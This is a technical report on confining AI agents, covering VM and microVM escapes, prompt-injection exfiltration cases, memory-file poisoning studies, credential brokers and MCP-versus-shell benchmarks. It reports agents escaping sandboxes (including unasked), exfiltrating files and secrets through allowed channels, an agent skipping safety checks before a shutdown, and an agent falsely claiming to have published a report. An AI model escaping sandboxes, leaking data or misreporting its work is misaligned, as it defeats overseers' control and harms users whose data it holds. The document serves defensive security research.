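The isolation that prevents the agent's code from reading the host's files also prevents endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the host from monitoring that code, because the VM appears to it as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork, but it acknowledged in May 2026 that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring.

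Moving the local MCP servers to the host made them easier to audit but less confined. Cloud sessions are more confined but harder to audit, because they run outside a company's computers, where its EDR software can't monitor them. Anthropic advises companies that rely on such software to consider this before adopting Cowork.

Developers can regain some visibility by monitoring the VM's boundary. Docker Sandboxes, for example, lists the domains a sandbox has contacted. Such a list could show that the documentation agent had visited an unexpected site, but not which command caused the visit or which files the agent had read first. A company that needs those details has to collect logs inside the VM. Code that takes over the VM might alter those logs unless the company promptly sends them elsewhere.

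### Are VMs enough for agents that can find software flaws?

In a test described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary QEMU VM three times after being told to try. The post challenges a view many engineers held until recently, that a VM is the safe choice for running untrusted code.

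The company concludes that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. It recommends isolation software with fewer features, prompt installation of updates, narrow access to networks and credentials, and active monitoring. It also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a clean environment each time. Keeping a VM open for hours is the easiest way to avoid start-up delays, but it conflicts with this advice because it gives an agent more time to look for a way out.

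The test was deliberately demanding. The agent was explicitly told to leave the VM, and its longest attempt took about 12 hours. Its loop ran outside the VM, so it could continue if the VM crashed. The host used an older version of Linux that receives some fixes late. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary agent would escape. It is still relevant because the final success came after the tester had installed the newest version of QEMU, and because Anthropic has also seen its models leave a sandbox to complete a task when nobody had asked them to leave.

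Trail of Bits then tried the same agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host computer but didn't escape, though Trail of Bits thinks it might have with more time. The result supports using a microVM with few features, but one failed attempt doesn't prove that Firecracker is safe. A frozen host is also a serious failure for a company that runs many customers' agents on one machine.

Some engineers object that the post's title goes too far. They argue that an agent needs a specific flaw to escape a VM, and that developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. VMs may therefore become safer as models improve. This argument depends on how quickly users receive the fixes. Trail of Bits found that some flaws stayed open on its machine after developers had fixed them in the original software, and a model can read the public fix and work out what was wrong.

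Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* argues, by contrast, that even Firecracker leaves too much exposed. Firecracker simulates few devices, but it relies on KVM in the host's kernel, which all the VMs on the machine share. Edera sells a competing hypervisor that simulates no devices by default, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Edera reports that a Trail of Bits audit of its product found no high-priority problems, but an audit can't be compared directly with the agent's attempt on Firecracker.

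Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* cites a memory error that an AI model found in Firecracker's code, which experts had tested heavily. The discovery shows that a small program can still contain flaws, but it also supports the other side's hope that models will help developers find them.

A few researchers think the most powerful models will need a different kind of isolation. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) proposed a hypervisor for models that could threaten humanity by accident or malice, and argued that ordinary virtualization techniques would not be enough. This design addresses a far greater danger than a documentation agent with a bad package.

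Whether an agent that reads web pages needs a separate computer, or only kernel rules that hide private files, depends on the model and on what else the computer contains. The kernel rules already prevent many simpler attacks. To get past them, a web page would have to get the model to find a way through the boundary, not just run one harmful command. That could take many hours, so a time limit would make it harder. But Sandlock assumes that the kernel is sound, which is hard to defend for an agent that is good at finding kernel flaws. A separate computer with nothing valuable on it may then be worth the expense.

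### Tests that would narrow the disagreement

The dispute over VMs continues partly because nobody has published a comparison under equal conditions. Testers could give the same agent the same time and budget to escape from bubblewrap, rootless Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and a QEMU VM with few devices. Each sandbox would need a fully updated host and enough repeated attempts to estimate how often the agent escaped and how long it took. If Firecracker held while the others failed, the case for microVMs would be much stronger than it is after one attempt. The tests would also need repeating with new models, which might escape sandboxes that held against older ones.

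Such a test would measure what an agent can do when told to escape. A second version should give it an ordinary job, such as writing the README, and put malicious instructions in the material it reads. If agents escaped often in the first version but not in the second, most developers could reasonably spend their effort on narrowing file and network access.

Deciding what belongs inside the sandbox requires evidence from real use. Anthropic has run Cowork with the agent loop inside the VM, outside it and in the cloud, so it could report how many harmful actions each design stopped and which tools the agent used for those that weren't stopped. If most of the actions that weren't stopped went through file tools and local MCP servers on the host, a stronger VM would have made little difference.

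## What can go wrong through channels the sandbox allows?

The documentation agent has to fetch web pages, download packages and send text to the model, and each of these connections can also carry data out. Some developers think a sound sandbox still removes most of the risk, because an attacker who controls the agent can reach only a few files and addresses. Others expect most harm to come through those few files and addresses, since an attacker can use them without breaking out of the sandbox.

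In its May 2026 account of its own products, Anthropic advises developers to limit the agent's environment first and steer the model's behavior second, and reports that standard isolation software had held up. But in two of the incidents it learned the most from, data left through a channel the design allowed.

### Three failures at Anthropic

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can contact only the addresses on its egress allowlist, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. The security company PromptArmor found that an attacker could use this API access to steal files, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A malicious document in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions and used that key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy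 allowed the upload because the API's address was on the allowlist.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that inspects requests to the Anthropic API and passes only those with the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the VM because a request's origin can be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a Cowork request looks the same as any other customer's. However, code with full control of the VM might be able to interfere with the proxy.

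The second case was an exercise in February 2026, when a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When the team repeated it 25 times, the agent complied 24 times.

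Claude Code's model-level defenses check whether an action matches what the user wants, so they did not help here, where the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack: a network rule that blocks the outgoing request and a file rule that hides the credentials. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies the network rule by default, but users have to add the file rule themselves. The 24 successes show that one prompt worked reliably, but they don't measure how often employees would fall for such an email.

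In the third case, commands could run before any permission applied. When a user opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. However, Claude Code read the project's own settings during startup, before asking. Those settings can include hooks, which run commands automatically, so a stranger's hook could run as soon as someone opened the project to review it. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Check Point, a security company, reported that project settings could also redirect Claude Code's traffic and expose the user's API key. In a shared workspace, one stolen key could give access to colleagues' files.

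Anthropic now waits until the user agrees to trust a folder before reading or running its project settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet, even though both happen locally. The fix lets users refuse before the settings take effect, but they still have to judge whether to trust the folder.

### An allowed address includes everything it offers

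After the Cowork upload, Anthropic concluded that each entry on its allowlist is better understood as a grant of every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. For example, an entry for GitHub might be meant to let the agent download code, but GitHub also lets people publish text.

Some allowed services forward data to other addresses. The Go programming language has a public service that fetches packages from whatever site the package name specifies. An agent that may contact only this service could put private data in a request for a package on an attacker's site, and the service would forward the request there. Ghosh (2026) describes this risk in *Tracekit Box*, a paper about a sandbox for agents, and sees no remedy except a shorter allowlist.

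Looking up a website's address can leak data too. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that a research agent in a training sandbox contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The network filter didn't cover DNS traffic.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured what happens when a developer closes such a channel and then reopens it for legitimate work. Their agent, which used a small local model, did 12 ordinary tasks, half of which required an upload to an approved service, and 18 tasks in which the files it read contained planted instructions. The researchers ran each task twice and checked what the services had received and which protected files had changed.

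| Protection | Attack runs that caused harm, of 36 | Ordinary runs completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| A check on each proposed call, including its destination | 6 | 24 |
| A sandbox with no network | 0 | 12 |
| The sandbox and the check, with approved requests sent from outside the sandbox | 4 | 24 |
| The same, but refusing requests that contain a known secret line | 2 | 24 |

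The sandbox stopped all the harm and all the uploads. When a program outside the sandbox sent the approved requests, the uploads worked again, but in four runs the agent sent a secret to the approved service. Checking the text for known secrets stopped two of these leaks. In the other two, both on the same task, the check missed the secret because it looked for the whole line and the agent sent only the value. In a separate test, an encoded secret also got past the check.

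Singh and Srinivasa then tried permitting only one fixed public message. The first version blocked both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected form. Accepting several forms of line break let both harmless uploads through while still blocking both attacks. This approach works for a status report with known contents, but nobody can list every acceptable README in advance. The study shows that checking where a request goes does not check what it contains, but it used one model on tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so its failure rates may not apply elsewhere.

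### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

The main remedy is to let the agent use credentials without holding them. A developer can do this with several mechanisms, often together:

- A scoped token is a temporary credential that permits only certain operations and soon expires, so a thief can do less with it than with a permanent key.
- A broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the real secret. The agent asks it to make a request, and the broker adds the secret and returns the result.
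- A proxy can check the requested operation as well as the address before it adds a credential, for example by permitting a download but not a deletion.

In Maiti's design for a healthcare company, the broker runs in a container beside the agent's. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere. The broker also limits how many requests the agent sends, where they go and how large they are.

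When one agent delegates work to another, the broker can issue a token that permits less at each step. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of code that ties each token to one agent and never lets a later token permit more than an earlier one. The broker blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded without it, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent. These were demonstrations of chosen attacks, so they don't show how the broker would fare against an attacker who studied it.

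In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker that adds API keys to requests, made by their own company, Corvic AI. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers couldn't find the key in the code's environment, in common storage locations or in requests to other sites. All 16 checks gave the expected result. A connection to a different service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, which leaked nothing but kept the agent from doing the work.

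The same researchers rated eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale up to 25. The rating for secrets that users paste into prompts fell from 25 to 4. Ratings fell less for planted instructions (25 to 12) and connections with too much access (20 to 15), because hiding a key doesn't reduce what it permits. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

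Hiding the user's keys also wouldn't have prevented the Cowork upload, because the attacker supplied the key. Anthropic's repair worked because its proxy separately checks for foreign keys and rejects them.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. Its engineers Mehta and Agarwal describe four early failures in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), none of which involved an attacker:

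- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. It read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse.
- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- The agent found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
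- The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which that had been safe.

Microsoft responded by separating the agent loop from the code it runs. Each agent's code and tools now run in a microVM that can't contact outside addresses by default and can't read or change the programs that control it. This addresses the first two failures, because the agent can no longer read the login code or send an image to an unapproved site.

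Tools in the microVM must log in to outside services, so they receive a handle, a stand-in that is useless by itself. When a tool sends a request, a proxy outside the microVM checks the handle and replaces it with a short-lived credential. Mehta and Agarwal state that each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. An agent with a handle for pushing a change to one branch of a repository can't use it on another repository or to change the repository's settings. These limits are much narrower than an allowlist entry for GitHub, but none of them restricts what the pushed change contains.

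Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about this. One passage describes a separate service that gives a short-lived token to the tool's process, while another says tool code never handles tokens. The difference matters because hostile code in that process could steal a token but would gain little from a handle.

The other two failures are harder to prevent. A tool can return a password as ordinary data, as happened with the customer's code. Microsoft is only piloting a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model. The shutdown was a permitted operation carried out with a valid credential. For now, Microsoft requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is also building a separate reviewer that would consider the operation, its target and whether the evidence for the operation is current.

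Mehta and Agarwal also report that their team recently found the agent could still perform an action through a second tool after they had blocked it in the first. They don't say how many harmful actions the new design has stopped, so their account is better evidence of what a careful team thinks is necessary than of how well the design works.

### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's Tracekit Box is an open-source sandbox that runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. Commands, connections and file changes pass through a few channels that a program on the host controls. A separate program approves or refuses each one and signs a record of it. Commands that the agent starts inside the microVM don't appear in the record unless they use one of these channels.

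When the agent contacts a website, the host looks up the address, so the microVM sends no DNS requests. If the site isn't on the allowlist, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The agent's changes come back as a list of edits, and the signing program accepts or rejects each file's edits separately. Edits to some sensitive files, such as those that control automated builds, also need the user's explicit consent.

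Ghosh's design uses placeholders for credentials, as OpenAI's hosted container does. For example, a user can tie a GitHub key to GitHub's API address and to one field of the request. The proxy inserts the real key only there, blocks requests that contain the placeholder or the key anywhere else, and removes the key from replies. By default, the proxy can read encrypted traffic only to sites that have a key attached. The key never enters the microVM, but the agent can still do anything the key permits at GitHub, whereas Microsoft's handle allows only one operation.

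All 13 end-to-end checks passed, including one in which the proxy blocked a placeholder in the wrong field. Each check covered only one example of a protection. Ghosh also sent large numbers of malformed inputs to the programs that handle untrusted data and found nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the record showed the right one. This supports Anthropic's warning that the parts a team builds itself tend to be the weakest.

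Ghosh states that the system controls whom an agent may contact but not what the agent sends them. Nobody has yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to get data out, and Ghosh hasn't measured how much the system slows an agent down.

### Trusted tools and untrusted text

An allowed channel can also bring in an attacker's instructions. A company might audit a GitHub connector's code and find nothing wrong. The connector can still load a README with planted instructions into the model's context, because the audit didn't cover the text it would later fetch. Anthropic therefore recommends scanning tool results before the model receives them, even when the tool is trustworthy.

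The risk also depends on where a tool runs. A user can read a local tool's code and stay on one version, while a remote tool can change after the user approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its directory and suggests trying any others on fake data first. Remote tools are often easier to confine than local ones, though, because they have only the data and credentials they receive.

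### Planted text in memory files

Text from a malicious page can persist into later sessions if it gets into the files where an agent keeps its notes, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. A sandbox doesn't prevent this if the agent has permission to update those files. Li and colleagues point out that the agent has no way to tell a line the user wrote from one a skill inserted.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) put harmful instructions in such files and then gave agents ordinary tasks. The three instructions were to add code that displays the user's private key, to use a package version with known flaws, and to promote a particular credit card. The table shows how often the agents followed each instruction in ten trials.

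| Model and agent | Expose the private key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models refused the obviously dangerous instruction but usually followed the one that looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package because it didn't run the command, but it did accept the instruction, so the score isn't evidence of caution. In some trials it copied the instruction into `AGENTS.md`, which Codex loads every time it starts.

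An agent can refuse a planted instruction but leave it in the file. In tests that ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 never recommended the card, but the planted text was still there at the end of nine of ten trials. In one example, the model warned the user and asked whether to delete the lines. That is reasonable caution about editing someone's files, but a weaker model might follow the instruction in a later session.

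Studies differ on how easily outside text gets into these files. Gadgil and colleagues tried this only in early exploration, and it didn't readily work. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports average success rates of 66.9% in Claude Code and 73.7% in OpenClaw. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, got text into memory in about 50% of attempts on OpenClaw and another agent, HERMES, and influenced later sessions in 41%. These last two teams designed attacks for this purpose, which may explain much of the difference. Some of Dash and colleagues' attacks contained only a false fact that seemed worth remembering, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss them.

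Companies already attempt something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to get AI assistants to remember a business as a trusted source. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. The count covers attempts, whether or not they worked.

A developer could make memory files read-only or start every job without them. Either would protect the documentation agent from last week's web page, but the agent would also forget the team's README preferences.

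### Permitted actions with the wrong content

Credential brokers and narrower tokens do little to prevent harm through operations the agent is allowed to perform. An agent that may publish a README can publish one that contains a private password or a malicious install command, and the address, credential and operation will all be correct. AgentBound failed to stop a redirected payment for the same reason. Systems that track data between stages can catch only some of these cases.

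Such an action also looks normal afterwards, as with Mitiga's test skill. Anthropic warns that the log then contains only a successful, authorized call. Tracekit Box's signatures can prove that nobody altered the record, but not that the recorded work was harmless. The agent's own account can't replace a log. In Singh and Srinivasa's test of the fixed public message, the agent was refused four times and each time claimed to have published its report.

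### Counting the routes that harm takes

The cases from Anthropic and Microsoft show that these failures can happen, but they don't show how often, because both companies chose which failures to describe and neither published the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. They could help by reporting how many harmful events they found per million sessions, and in how many of those events the agent broke through the sandbox rather than using a permitted channel. Harm through a permitted channel is hard to notice, so they would also need to put harmless fake secrets in test accounts and check whether any turned up elsewhere.

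A controlled experiment could then test the remedies. Researchers could give the same current models the same tasks behind each of four defenses: an address list, a credential broker, a proxy that checks operations, and a proxy that also checks content. They would need to give attackers time to adapt to each defense, then count the secrets leaked and the tasks completed. If checking operations stopped nearly all the leaks, developers who trust a well-designed sandbox would be largely right. If agents kept leaking data through operations their tasks required, a stronger boundary would help little, and developers would have to restrict what each agent can read before it sends anything.

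## Which designs complete tasks reliably, and at what cost?

Limits on the documentation agent are useful only if it still writes a correct README, and does so again after the next release. Supporters of typed tools expect them to make agents more reliable, because a schema can reject a malformed request before anything runs. Supporters of the shell expect agents to finish more jobs when they can try another command after one fails. Others think agents mostly lack know-how, which a written skill can supply. Developers also disagree about dividing work between agents, because a second agent can catch the first one's mistakes, but each extra step or handover can fail.

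### How errors add up over a task

Suppose the README takes ten steps, and each try at a step has a 95% chance of success, regardless of how other tries went. If the agent tries each step only once, it completes all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it detects every failed step and retries it once, a step fails only when both tries fail. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time (1 − 0.05²), and the whole task succeeds about 97.5% of the time.

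The gain depends on how many failures the agent detects, and how early:

| Arrangement | Task succeeds | Extra steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | None |
| One check at the end that catches 90% of failed runs, then one full rerun | 81% | 36% |
| A check after each step that catches 90% of failures, then one retry of that step | 93% | 4.5% |
| The same, but the check catches every failure | 97.5% | 5% |

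Checking between steps is more reliable and cheaper here than checking at the end. But the arithmetic assumes that checks cost nothing and never reject good work, and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first.

Some failures also leave no sign that a retry is needed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to act as another user in ServiceNow, a system companies use for IT support. The agent sent a request to what looked like the right address and got back a success code, but the switch to that user never took effect. In a test in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), one agent exited without an error although it had never applied the patch it was given.

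Second tries can also do much worse than first ones, since a model that misunderstood the task the first time often misunderstands it again. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on shopping tasks on a simulated website. After a failed action, the system accepted the next attempt 50% of the time when the model wrote commands and 77% when it made MCP-style calls. The model went on to complete the task in only 18% and 34% of those cases.

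### Success every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* attempts, averaged over the tasks. If there are *N* tasks and task *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ,

pass^k = (*p*₁ᵏ + *p*₂ᵏ + … + *p*_Nᵏ) / *N*.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^4 (the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed) of 0.8⁴, or 41%. A second agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half also averages 80%, but its pass^4 is (1 + 0.6⁴)/2, or 56%. The second agent is easier to work with if the team can identify the tasks it always completes and have a person check the others.

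The first agent has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. That figure matters when a test can pick out the successful attempt, but a team that runs the documentation agent after every release needs it to work each time.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, used pass^k to compare six ways of giving a coding agent roughly the same abilities. Three models each tried to fix 65 reported software problems, ten times with each setup, for 11,700 runs in all. The average success rate was similar across setups, but consistency wasn't. The table gives pass^9 for three of them:

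| Model | Shell only | Shell plus simple tools | Python code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

The simple tools search the code, show part of a file, replace a piece of text and create a file. The shell can do all of this too, but the agents wrote fewer malformed commands and broke fewer edits with the simple tools. The weakest model, which made the most such errors, gained the most. Kimi K2.5's gain of 1.4 points is less than one task out of 65, although it persisted when the researchers ran three times as many attempts.

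This supports adding typed tools to a shell, but it doesn't test replacing the shell, which the agents kept throughout. The two stronger models used more tokens with the simple tools because they made several calls for work that one compound command could have done. Writing Python was the most efficient method, using 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than the shell alone, but it never improved pass^9.

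### Narrow tools, general tools and the shell

Bechard and colleagues, who work for ServiceNow, compared agents on 729 office tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow, the code-hosting system GitLab, and ERPNext, which handles orders and accounts. One agent used existing MCP servers, one used a web browser, and one had a terminal from which it could send requests to each system's programming interface. In a follow-up test, a fourth agent had no shell and only one tool, which could send any request to that interface. Dividing the average cost of a task by the success rate gives the cost of each completed task:

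| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6: completed | Claude Sonnet 4.6: cost per completed task | Claude Opus 4.6: completed | Claude Opus 4.6: cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing MCP servers | 32.9% | $1.55 | 39.2% | $1.48 |
| Web browser | 72.2% | $4.56 | 79.9% | $4.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.77 | 78.7% | $1.55 |
| One general tool | 73.5% | $0.20 | 79.2% | $0.32 |

The MCP agents failed mostly because the servers lacked the operations they needed. One agent, asked to order an iPad, found it in the catalog but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks required an operation that none of them provided. When Bechard and colleagues counted only the 444 tasks that the servers could in principle handle, the MCP agents still did worse, completing 52% to 60%, depending on the model,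 compared with 73% to 79% for the terminal agents. Many tools let the agent set only a few of a record's fields.

The result for the single general tool shows that neither MCP nor the lack of a shell caused most of the gap. An MCP server could offer that same tool. A developer who wants narrow typed operations for safety therefore has to make sure they cover the work, including fields that someone will want to set later.

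An agent completes more tasks with a general tool because the tool's schema allows almost anything, so its access has to be limited some other way. Bechard and colleagues would limit it through the permissions on the agent's credential. In the ServiceNow runs they analyzed, 97.3% of the terminal agent's tool calls were requests to the system's interface, so an account with narrow rights would have limited those calls more than a list of permitted commands. They also found that narrow tools hadn't kept agents within the intended operations. On 12 tasks, an MCP agent created a script on the ServiceNow server and ran it to reach data that none of its tools exposed.

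These tests favor the terminal in some ways. The tasks were short, and the general-purpose agents could rely on what models already know about well-documented systems. The graders also checked only whether the requested change had been made. A separate audit of the agents' requests found few unintended changes, but the researchers included no attacks, and they say the results don't show that terminal agents are ready to run unsupervised.

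### What MCP costs in tokens

Practitioners have reported that MCP uses 3 to 35 times as many tokens as the command line. Alier Forment and colleagues tested this on one fixed GitHub task with six operations: find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) and count the files in a folder. They ran the task with five models and seven agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and inspected the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's account.

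In 13 cases, the same program and model finished the task with both MCP and the command line. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Token counts also varied between identical runs, typically by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the 13 differences were small enough to be ordinary variation. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive, and these results make any single multiplier for MCP's token use hard to believe.

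The choice of agent program mattered much more. With no MCP server attached, a completed run took a median of 14,660 tokens in pi, a minimal program, and 410,797 in Claude Code, or 28 times as many. Claude Code's figure comes from only two completed runs. Part of the difference is that Claude Code sends its own 27 tool definitions with every request, but the programs differ in many other ways whose effects the study didn't separate.

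Hermes sends only seven tool definitions and fetches the rest when the model requests them. The other programs send all 44 of the GitHub server's definitions every time. Hermes used about a third as many tokens with MCP as the others, but because only one program used this design, the difference could have another cause.

Neither the command line nor MCP was clearly more reliable. Each failed in 3 of 19 runs, and in 4 of 29 in a later set of repeats. Without the smallest model, the command line failed once in 14 runs and MCP three times, but that is too few failures to show a difference in reliability. Failed runs used about twice as many tokens as completed ones, so an unreliable design costs more even without counting the work of repairing any damage.

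Agents also didn't always use the interface they were given. In an earlier trial, Alier Forment and colleagues attached an MCP server to 21 runs, and only six used its tools exclusively. Naming the interface in the prompt made little difference. When the researchers removed the credentials for the alternative route, every command-line run with recorded tool calls used only the command line, although a few MCP runs still mixed in shell commands. A developer who wants every action to pass through a typed server faces the same problem, and can also remove the agent's credentials for other routes.

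### The same actions in two formats

Shi and colleagues generated an MCP-style interface and a command-style interface from the same list of actions, so that the tools could do the same things in both, and ran both through the same program. Six models tried household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments. The command format scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and the MCP format in eight.

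Some of the differences between the two formats were large. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% on household tasks with commands and 20.1% with MCP-style calls, but it did better with MCP on shopping tasks, 64.4% against 59.5%. The scores of DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, never differed by more than four points between formats. Developers who use a small model should therefore test both formats on their own tasks. With a strong model, they can probably choose for other reasons, such as which format is easier to check against a permission list.

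*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, rating MCP and the command line on 14 dimensions. It favors MCP on nine, the command line on three and neither on two. The paper supports these ratings with worked examples and cited figures, many from companies that sell related products, and reports no experiment of its own. It also assumes that the MCP server is properly configured, but that command-line access means an unrestricted shell on the host. A shell in a sandbox with a narrow credential would do better on several of the security dimensions.

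Their token figures are calculations too. They estimate that fetching tool definitions on demand would cut the definitions for an 80-tool GitHub server from 55,000 tokens to 1,570 when an agent uses two of the tools. That is plausible, but definitions are only part of what an agent processes, and the measured difference for Hermes was about threefold. Malik and colleagues recommend commands for local work and MCP wherever an action needs shared credentials, approval or an audit record. That division makes sense for permissions, regardless of its effect on reliability.

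### Skills that people write and skills that agents write

The largest test of skills is Li, Liu and colleagues' *SkillsBench* (2026). It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, software and natural science, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with skills that people wrote or selected for that kind of problem, and an automatic test checks whether the agent succeeded. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent program three times on each task, with and without the skills.

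The curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. In a third condition, which covered three of the combinations, the agent first wrote its own skills and then solved the task with only those:

| Agent and model | Success without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
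| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The researchers found three causes for the losses. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skills contained mistakes stated with confidence.

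Curated skills also lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because a skill prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked. Short, focused skills added about 19 to 22 points, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7. A README skill that gives the team's house style and the two commands that usually fail may therefore be more useful than a complete manual.

The average gain is probably higher than most users would see, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The study also didn't compare skills with other text of the same length, so some of the gain could come from the longer prompt.

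Users also have to get the right skill loaded. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks with irrelevant skills mixed in, keeping the total at five per task, and success dropped substantially even though the right skills were still available. The problem grows when a job needs several skills because, as Yin and colleagues point out, the model has to match every one of them to the request. If it finds each of three skills 90% of the time, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

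The finding on self-written skills has changed since the benchmark first appeared. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version with seven combinations, in which self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable because, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the benchmark's maintainers have since replaced some tasks and changed the instructions, skills or environments of others.

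Bechard and colleagues got the opposite result with a different procedure. Their terminal agent worked through all the tasks in order and could save notes as it went. Its success rate rose by 3.4 points on ServiceNow, 5.3 on ERPNext and 1.6 on GitLab, and the average cost of a ServiceNow task fell by 43.7%. It mostly noted pitfalls, such as a field whose name suggests the reverse of what it does.

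The likely explanation is that these agents wrote down what they had just learned and then worked on similar tasks, whereas the SkillsBench agents wrote their skills before attempting the task. This suggests that the documentation agent should save a note once it has found why an installation test failed. Bechard and colleagues advise treating such notes as untrusted when an agent reads them during a later task.

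### Whether more agents add checks or failures

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that divides network repairs among four agents. The first classifies the incident and decides whether the system should handle it. The second writes a plan with conditions for success and for stopping. The third carries out the plan, and the fourth then checks the network and reverses the change if the repair didn't work. If an agent doesn't respond in time, the system calls a person.

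A large cloud provider has used the system in production. Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, reports that it resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers. The paper, from June 2026, doesn't give the number of incidents or the share that falls into those categories. It also doesn't compare the system with a single agent, so the results show that a divided system can work in production, but not that it works because it is divided.

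The provider also granted this independence in stages. The system starts by suggesting actions, then acts with prior approval, and acts alone on a category of incident only after a sustained record of success. If failures in that category rise, it automatically loses permission to act alone. A 90% success rate in such a system partly reflects which incidents it is allowed to handle.

Adding agents could also weaken a pipeline's checking if each agent leaves problems for the others to catch. In the ten-step calculation, a check helps only if it happens and catches errors. If the documentation agent's writing stage relies on the test stage to verify the commands, and the test stage relies on the writing stage to do it, the extra stage adds a handover but no check. Malik's design avoids this by making one agent responsible for verification, using criteria the planning agent set in advance.

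Two agents that run on the same model may also miss the same problems. Malik's system requires several separate model calls to agree on critical decisions, and it checks every plan with ordinary code. The code check is more reassuring, because a fixed rule doesn't repeat the model's mistakes.

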